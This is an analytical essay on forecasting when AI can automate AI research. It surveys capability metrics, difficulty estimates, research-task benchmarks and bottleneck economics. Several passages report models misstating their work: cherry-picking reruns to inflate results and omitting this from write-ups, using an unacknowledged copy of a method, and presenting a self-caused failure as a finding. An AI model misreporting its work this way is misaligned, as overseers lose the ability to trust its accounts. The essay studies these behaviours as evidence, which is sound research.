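*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0% because of its zero for memory, but raising that zero to 1 point out of 10 would lift the result to about 49%. The geometric mean therefore seems too sensitive to a single low score, since GPT-5 was clearly not useless and such a small improvement would not have taken it halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and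 colleagues themselves recommend reporting all ten scores, and warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would still have a severe handicap.

The total is even harder to interpret as a measure of how far AI is from doing AI research autonomously. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, 17 were for vision, hearing and speed, and 6 were for working memory, where models mainly struggled with images and sound. Most AI research depends little on these abilities. None of the ten scores directly measures skill in choosing experiments.

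Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the scores to forecast whether closing each gap would take only ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer. They concluded that ordinary work would probably be enough for everything except long-term memory, which needed a breakthrough. On some tests of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people.

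They also found that at least one gap, models' poor performance on visual logic puzzles, had probably been mislabeled as a weakness in reasoning. The models did much worse when an engineer enlarged some of the puzzles without changing their logic, and they scored far higher on another visual test when they received the problems as text. Both results suggest that the models could reason about the puzzles but had trouble seeing them.

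Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had increased this confidence. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, thinks nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, because there has been no measurable progress on continual learning. A score that stays at zero gives forecasters no trend to extend, but they could still estimate how hard the problem is in some other way, with much less confidence.

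### Estimating difficulty from first principles

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, proposed such a method after looking at how earlier lists had failed. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, starts with a 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Systems that learned from examples soon proved this wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. Economists then began to describe AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before systems that generate text and images became widespread.

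In each case, people had assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. Erdil's examples are all predictions that proved too pessimistic, or at least too narrow, and someone could collect equally embarrassing optimistic ones. But his examples show that an ability missing from every current system can arrive within a few years.

For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil recommends reasoning from the human brain, the available training data and how hard it is to get feedback. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30. About 10²⁴ operations should therefore be enough to learn any human intellectual skill, given an algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already have that much computing power and, on most tasks, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, so they lack only the algorithm.

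Evolution found one, using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit that Erdil derives from physics. Erdil put the computation that AI developers had used so far at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, and expected it to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three powers of ten. If the discovery is equally likely to come at each power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance of making it by 2030 is:

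3 / (45 − 30) = 20%.

Starting from 10²⁶ instead gives about 16%. Erdil halved the 20% to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true figure was significantly higher than the resulting 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 50%. The method is still useful because it also predicts which abilities will come first. Combined with Moravec's paradox, it implies AI should reach human level soonest where it has plenty of data and evolution has given people little advantage. Erdil includes scientific reasoning here, although an influential study of how language models would affect jobs had treated scientific skill as a sign that a task would resist automation.

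### Gaps that have closed

Erdil's prediction about scientific reasoning has held up well, at least in mathematics. In 2024 one of Owen's participants thought that predicting the next word was far from the kind of reasoning needed for mathematical ability. Models that year could barely solve high-school competition problems, as Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow in 88 hours. Deep reasoning no longer belongs on a list of missing capabilities, at least for well-specified problems.

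Engineering has changed almost as quickly. Owen's six doubters were probably too cautious about AI's ability to run well-defined experiments. According to Anthropic figures that Patel cites, Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" work is a looser standard than doing it without people, but that share is still well beyond what most of the eight had expected by 2029.

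AISI's statement that people outperformed AI on tasks longer than a few hours also became outdated in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours.

It is harder to judge whether AI systems still lack original insight, because people have meant different things by it. Most of AISI's experts agreed that AI systems had failed to produce original insights of scientific value, but the mathematical results surely meet that standard. Hassabis had asked for AI that could invent conjectures, not only prove existing ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions".

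### Gaps that remain, and ways around them

Learning from experience is still a weakness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two of the leading models of spring 2026 handled unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. Their successors may do much better. But in November, Patel still complained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

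AI still lacks a child's ability to learn, but Patel now believes that AI can get around this gap and no longer thinks it will hold up AI research for long. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without that ability would work out how to build AGI. Less than a year later, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

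Mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI had solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep questions, and Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject as well as collect proofs, while AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. An AI system that tries many combinations of known ideas could therefore be even more useful to these companies than to mathematicians.

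Patel gives the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, believes that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many of its ideas were already known. This resembles the story of belief propagation, and it weakens the argument that new paradigms need a special kind of creativity. But such connections look easier in hindsight than they were, because a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick the right combination from among a huge number of others that led nowhere.

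Patel also discusses a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of why the first stage of training language models improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. If most progress comes from work like this, AI could speed progress up a great deal before inventing anything as important as the transformer.

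The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu objected that improving a score is easier than turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't improve by cheating, which she said is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before or how quickly it masters a new video game. Those measures are useful, but they don't show which of a thousand possible experiments deserves a large share of a company's computing power. Redwood Research's view that little AI research is well-specified also suggests that the comparison with mathematics is too favourable. AI has managed without some of the listed abilities in mathematics, but it is still a prediction that it can do so in AI research. Greenblatt made that prediction more than a year before Patel came to agree with it.

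Erdil had argued against judging AI by its present limits, but he expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a discussion on 27 November with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. This is probably earlier than his previous estimate, since a 2025 joint interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

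Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how much AI researchers could speed up progress with a fixed amount of computing power and data, not about a particular missing ability. Erdil doubts the speedup would be as large as Kokotajlo expects. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly afterwards. If he is right, efficient learning would follow autonomous AI research rather than be a requirement for it.

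Erdil also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Patel says learning new games quickly is one of the main things people still do better than AI. An AI system that could learn a new game about as fast as a person would close part of the learning gap, but it might still be unable to get better at one job over six months, which is what Patel first asked for in 2025.

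## What do tests of real research work show?

In 2026, several groups gave AI systems pieces of real research and compared the results with what people had produced. The best systems beat hired experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem, but AI systems failed at carrying out whole projects. These tests are better evidence of which capabilities are missing than interviews are, although most are very small.

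### Whole projects

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can discover a training method as good as one people recently discovered. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, and cut off their internet access. Each model had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that train AI models). The model had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and keep trying until it succeeded or gave up.

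On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seems to have been a copy of earlier ones. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Picking the best of such runs can make a useless method look good. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

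Finding the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial copy of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

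However, SDPO is a demanding standard because it worked. Many other researchers were presumably trying to improve training at the same time and found nothing as good. A skilled person with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well have failed too.

InnovationEval gave the models a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) aims to test research that has no such score. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and people who wrote that paper grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues distrust ordinary peer review for this purpose. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer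 can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate GPU budget, and full internet access. The authors gave the agent's paper on personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and its other paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

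The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and needed human help with only one software fault. In a survey that Kirgis and colleagues gave their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the papers' authors had started with.

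The agents then abandoned those hypotheses too easily. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data. When they failed, it concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

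The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell how well the AI reviewers judged papers, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

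Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated research system called the AI Scientist, said that stricter software around the model could easily have fixed some of these problems (*Nature* news story, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the software was the main cause, though a system designed for research might still have done better.

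The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers to the questions. Any resulting bias probably matters little, since both papers were clearly poor and exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. A bigger problem is that the test had only two questions. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on one question in three would still fail both 44% of the time.

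### Experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a smaller part of research. It measures "experimental taste", or how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once someone else has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks include selecting data for training a language model and making a model resist malicious prompts.

In each attempt, a Researcher, either the model under test or a human expert, described experiments in words and read reports on the results. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so the Researcher gained nothing from being a better programmer. The Researcher had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and 120 hours in total. It could see its scores on one set of data, but the final score came from a separate set that it never saw.

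Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the task's baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

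compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed, to reach the same score.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker one's final score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes lower after 40 hours, at a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They then take a geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average out to 1. For models far from the experts' level, they compare through an intermediate model and convert the result.

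| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Best human expert | 1 | (baseline) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 typically needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The interval corresponds to a range of 9 to 35 hours. It is wide mainly because the multipliers for individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, so another set of eight tasks could have produced quite a different average. Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper, at an average of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert.

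Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's compute multiplier. Until December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The multiplier grows 16-fold in a year if it doubles every 3 months, and about 5-fold if it doubles every 5 months. The faster trend is based on less than a year of models.

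The models' final scores have grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as an attempt goes on. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1, and each doubling of computing time adds 0.1. A model that is always 0.1 ahead finishes at 1.1, which is only 10% better, but it reaches the expert's final score in half the computing time, so its compute multiplier is 2. The compute multiplier matters more for forecasting if scarce computing power is holding research back, while the final score matters more if the aim is to find something that experts would not have found with a longer attempt.

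Models have also improved slowly at predicting the results of experiments. A Researcher that could do this well could often skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, repeating the previous score, and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

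None of the models' ideas were very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 submissions with the existing literature, and it found none with a wholly new component. The human experts didn't invent anything either, since about 92% of their submissions tuned or combined known methods and the rest modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to reward invention, so TasteVal can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing methods.

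Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, which moved the median date for superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on their small tasks.

### Choosing the question

TasteVal gives the Researcher its problem, so it doesn't test the choice of problem, an important part of research taste. SnyderBench tests the choice of question separately from the design of the study, though in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose studies of American politics, 15 times each. The models first read summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. AI models and PhD candidates then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly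 cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Since January 2026, almost all of the two companies' leading models have beaten Snyder on design, largely because they learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or law makes it possible to tell cause from coincidence. But the graders still mostly thought the models' questions were less valuable.

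This second result is hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it. That doesn't seem to explain their result, since the graders did not know who had written each proposal. A simpler possibility is that a short summary doesn't give enough information to judge a question.

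Researchers can agree about the quality of ideas to some extent. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs, and estimated that people agreed 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model was clearly worse than people and perhaps not much better than chance. Newer versions may do better, however, and agreeing with experts is only an indirect sign of good judgement.

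In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025. Instead of using human graders, they compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This is almost the reverse of what Hall and Myers found, probably because the two tests reward different things. A grader can be impressed by an excellent design that nobody has tried, but the same design counts as a miss when compared with published work.

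In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which two other AI models reviewed. The reviewers gave the papers 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. They gave the questions 3.2 and 3.4, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they thought a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. The agents seem to have chosen questions they could answer safely. But AI reviewers may also have poor taste, so these ratings are weak evidence.

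### Everyday work at a research group

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, so 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

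*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A model can evidently lead on a general capability score and still fall short in the everyday work of a research group.

AI's failure on every task is less bad than it sounds, because if testers remove each task that AI masters, it will always fail the ones that remain. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try and staff had begun to use it for that.

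### How both results can be true

The tests used different models, which partly explains how AI could beat experts at designing experiments and still be unable to complete a research project. The shadow evaluation relied mainly on Opus 4.8, which did not beat the experts on TasteVal either, with a multiplier of 0.84. At the recent rate of progress, it was only about four months behind Opus 5.5. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar difference between models in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas.

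Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 had an estimated multiplier of 1.68 on TasteVal but failed InnovationEval, even though it probably knew the answer. The tests also set different standards. On TasteVal, a model has to beat someone who has spent a few days on an unfamiliar problem with 40 hours of computing. On InnovationEval, it has 75 times as much computing but has to match a successful published method. The shadow evaluation requires a paper good enough for a leading conference, on a question that took its authors months.

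TasteVal's tasks also have a clear score, which most research lacks. In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the Researcher that a score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also had the score when they set the baseline, and would presumably have done worse without it. Even so, a clear score probably explains a good part of the models' success.

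Execution could be another difference, since TasteVal's Coder did all the programming. But when Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the Coder's job as well as its own, its multiplier fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. The agents in the shadow evaluation also had little trouble with engineering. In InnovationEval, however, models could not reproduce SDPO's gains even when they knew how it worked. AI systems can evidently write and run experimental code, but they may still struggle to get the full benefit of a complicated method, which can take many rounds of working out why it is underperforming.

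False claims of success also matter much less on TasteVal than in a real project, because hidden data determined the final score and Jaffe and Sherburn discarded any submission that broke the rules. They found no violations in the final submissions of the current leading models. In a real project, colleagues decide what to do next from the researcher's own account. If they can't trust it, they have to check everything, which uses up much of the time the AI saved. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, if anything too readily.

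### The capabilities that seem to be missing

The models' most consistent weakness, seen in four of the tests, was in judging how much a result shows. On TasteVal, the best human experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. On InnovationEval, models took advantage of the same kind of random variation to make their methods look better. In the shadow evaluation, Opus 4.8 treated a few small failed experiments as proof that an approach could not work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, it allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Two of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had expected validation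 to be the real difficulty.

AI systems also seem bad at deciding when to persist and when to start again. The agents in the shadow evaluation abandoned their best ideas within hours and then spent days refining weak ones, and Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that was known to work. This may partly be because they misread early results, which would also lead them to drop the wrong projects. AI systems may be getting better at this. On TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still making progress after 30 of the 40 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

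The evidence that AI systems are bad at choosing questions is weaker. The graders in SnyderBench disagreed with each other, and both whole-project tests set the goal in advance. Kapoor told *Nature* that the shadow evaluation had not tested the ability to choose questions.

Of the main tests, only TasteVal covers enough models to show a trend in AI research, and all its tasks are small. InnovationEval used a single discovery and the shadow evaluation used two papers. They show that recent models can fail at whole projects, but not how often a company would get a useful result if it ran hundreds of projects. The tests also don't show how much these failures matter to a company trying to build better models. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' research depends on open-ended questions like theirs, and how much consists of improving scores that a program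 can check.

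## How far can one missing capability hold research back?

Suppose AI systems could do everything in AI research except judge how much a result shows, the weakness that appeared most often in the tests. Research might barely speed up, because every project would wait for a person's judgement, or it might go ten times as fast, with people doing only the judging. A forecaster who overlooks a missing capability makes a much bigger mistake in the first case than in the second. Which case occurs depends on how much of the work needs the capability and whether more of something else can make up for its absence.

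### The bottleneck formula

A project might take a team 100 days, 90 of them on work that AI can speed up and 10 on interpreting results, which only people can do. If AI makes its part ten times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 9. The project then takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 10 days, so it could be at most 10 times as fast.

In general, let *f* be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. The project now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time, so:

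speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer.

| Share of work sped up (*f*) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A 20-fold speed-up requires AI to help with more than 95% of the work. At 97%, AI would have to do its part about 49 times as fast as people.

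An overlooked human task matters more as AI gets faster. When AI is 10 times as fast as people, raising *f*, the share of the work AI helps with, from 90% to 99% increases the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 9.2. When AI is 100 times as fast, the same change increases it from 9.2 to about 50. The modest speed-ups seen so far are therefore weak evidence of what is still missing. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The bottleneck formula allows that speed-up once AI helps with about 41% of the work.

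A company whose research goes 9.2 times as fast may still need people. If AI can't interpret results at all, dismissing the staff would stop every project at that stage. More realistically, AI might do it badly. Suppose it had to repeat so many experiments to interpret results well enough that this stage took 20 days instead of 10. AI alone would then finish a project in 20.9 days, which is 4.8 times as fast as the original team. But dismissing the staff would still slow the company's research by almost half, so it would fail Cotra's 25% test for full automation.

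Estimating *f* is hard for a capability that nobody has identified, because the work that needs it may not appear on anyone's list of tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point in September 2026 about an Anthropic chart of how far AI had automated the company's research tasks. He expects companies to give AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to keep the work between tasks that is hard to formalise. The precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

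### Complements and substitutes

The amount of each kind of work that a research project needs is flexible, but the bottleneck formula treats it as the same for every project. For example, a team that can't tell which of five experiments is the most promising can run all five if the code is quick enough to write.

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, two kinds of work are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A high σ means that they are close substitutes, like butter and margarine. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. If *C* is the amount of code a researcher produces and *N* the amount of all other research work, each relative to its level before AI, then research output is:

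*Y* = [β*C*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − β)*N*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *Y* = *C*<sup>β</sup>*N*<sup>1−β</sup>, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

The gain also depends on what people do with the time they save. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day on code, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. If the researcher still codes for five hours, they produce ten times as much code but no more of anything else, which adds nothing to research output if the two are perfect complements. If they instead code for 0.9 hours and spend 9.1 on the rest, both kinds of output rise by a factor of 1.8. The bottleneck formula gives the same figure because it assumes that people move their time to the part AI can't do, so a company whose engineers can't interpret experiments would gain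 less.

For a researcher who divides the time in the best possible way, the overall uplift *U* is:

*U* = [β*s*<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>.

At σ = 0 this is exactly the bottleneck formula, with β in place of *f*. These are the results for the researcher in the example:

| σ | Time spent coding with AI | Uplift | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 | 4 |
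| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | none |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 | none |

It is better to spend less time on code when the two kinds of work are complements (σ below 1) and more when they are substitutes.

The upper limit is very sensitive to σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives it for research in which people alone can do a share 1 − *f* of the tasks. However much AI labour is available, the speed-up cannot exceed:

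1 / (1 − *f*)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>.

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the speed-up is limited to 10 times at σ = 0 but 100 times at σ = 0.5. A 20-fold speed-up becomes possible once AI can do about 78% of the tasks at σ = 0.5, compared with 95% at σ = 0. But getting near the higher limit takes an enormous amount of AI labour. With *f* = 90% and σ = 0.5, AI that is 10 times as fast as people speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 6.8, not much more than the 5.3 at σ = 0. AI that is 100 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 28, compared with 9.2 at σ = 0. The value of σ therefore matters more as AI improves, as does an overlooked task.

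The best direct evidence on σ comes from ordinary software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer et al., 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes they made by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%. The estimated σ between AI output and human effort was 0.25, which makes them strong complements. For example, an agent can write a whole set of changes, but a person still has to review it.

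AI research may be more flexible than this, since researchers don't have to prepare most experimental code for customers. Counting releases also misses improvements in what each release contains. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that writing much more code yields much more of what the code was meant to produce.

### From more code to more research

According to Anthropic, its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

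Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83.

The uplift barely changes for other plausible values of σ. At σ = 0.5, researchers would cut their coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.75. At σ = 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, so AI would have to make it only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift would be 2.91. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects almost cancel. When code is a strong complement, AI must have sped up coding more to explain the eightfold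 increase, but each extra line adds less to research. The effects cancel this closely only because 8 happens to be near *e*², about 7.4.

The eightfold increase would also rule out a strict bottleneck. If coding and other research work were perfect complements, researchers who used to spend half their time coding would have no use for more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. Kwa doubts that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast, or that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it, and therefore concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

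But if code and the rest of research really are strong complements, researchers must be producing a lot of code they don't need. Kwa acknowledges that AI may use more lines to do the same thing, that some of the extra code is barely useful, and that people enjoy coding with AI and may do too much of it.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush estimates that real output has grown about 2.5 times if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and about half of the code has very little value. The uplift would then be the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6, rather than 2.

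In partial reply, Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the total by more than a factor of about 2. Code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, but anecdotally the newer models were not much wordier than the ones before them. Kwa also modeled a case in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. The uplift was still 2.3 to 2.7, or 1.8 to 2.1 after a rough correction for wordiness.

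The GitHub study supports Rush. If its developers had also spent half their time coding, Kwa's simplest formula would give an uplift of √2.8, or about 1.7, from their 180% increase in changes, but their releases rose by a factor of only 1.3. An uplift of about 2 still seems to me a reasonable estimate for Anthropic, but the code figures can't show whether AI's weaknesses limit research a little or a lot.

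Kwa suggests estimating σ by measuring how researchers now spend their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is close to 1, and if they spend much less, σ is lower.

Kwa converts researcher uplift into a speed-up of overall progress using a formula suggested by Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. By this formula, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5.

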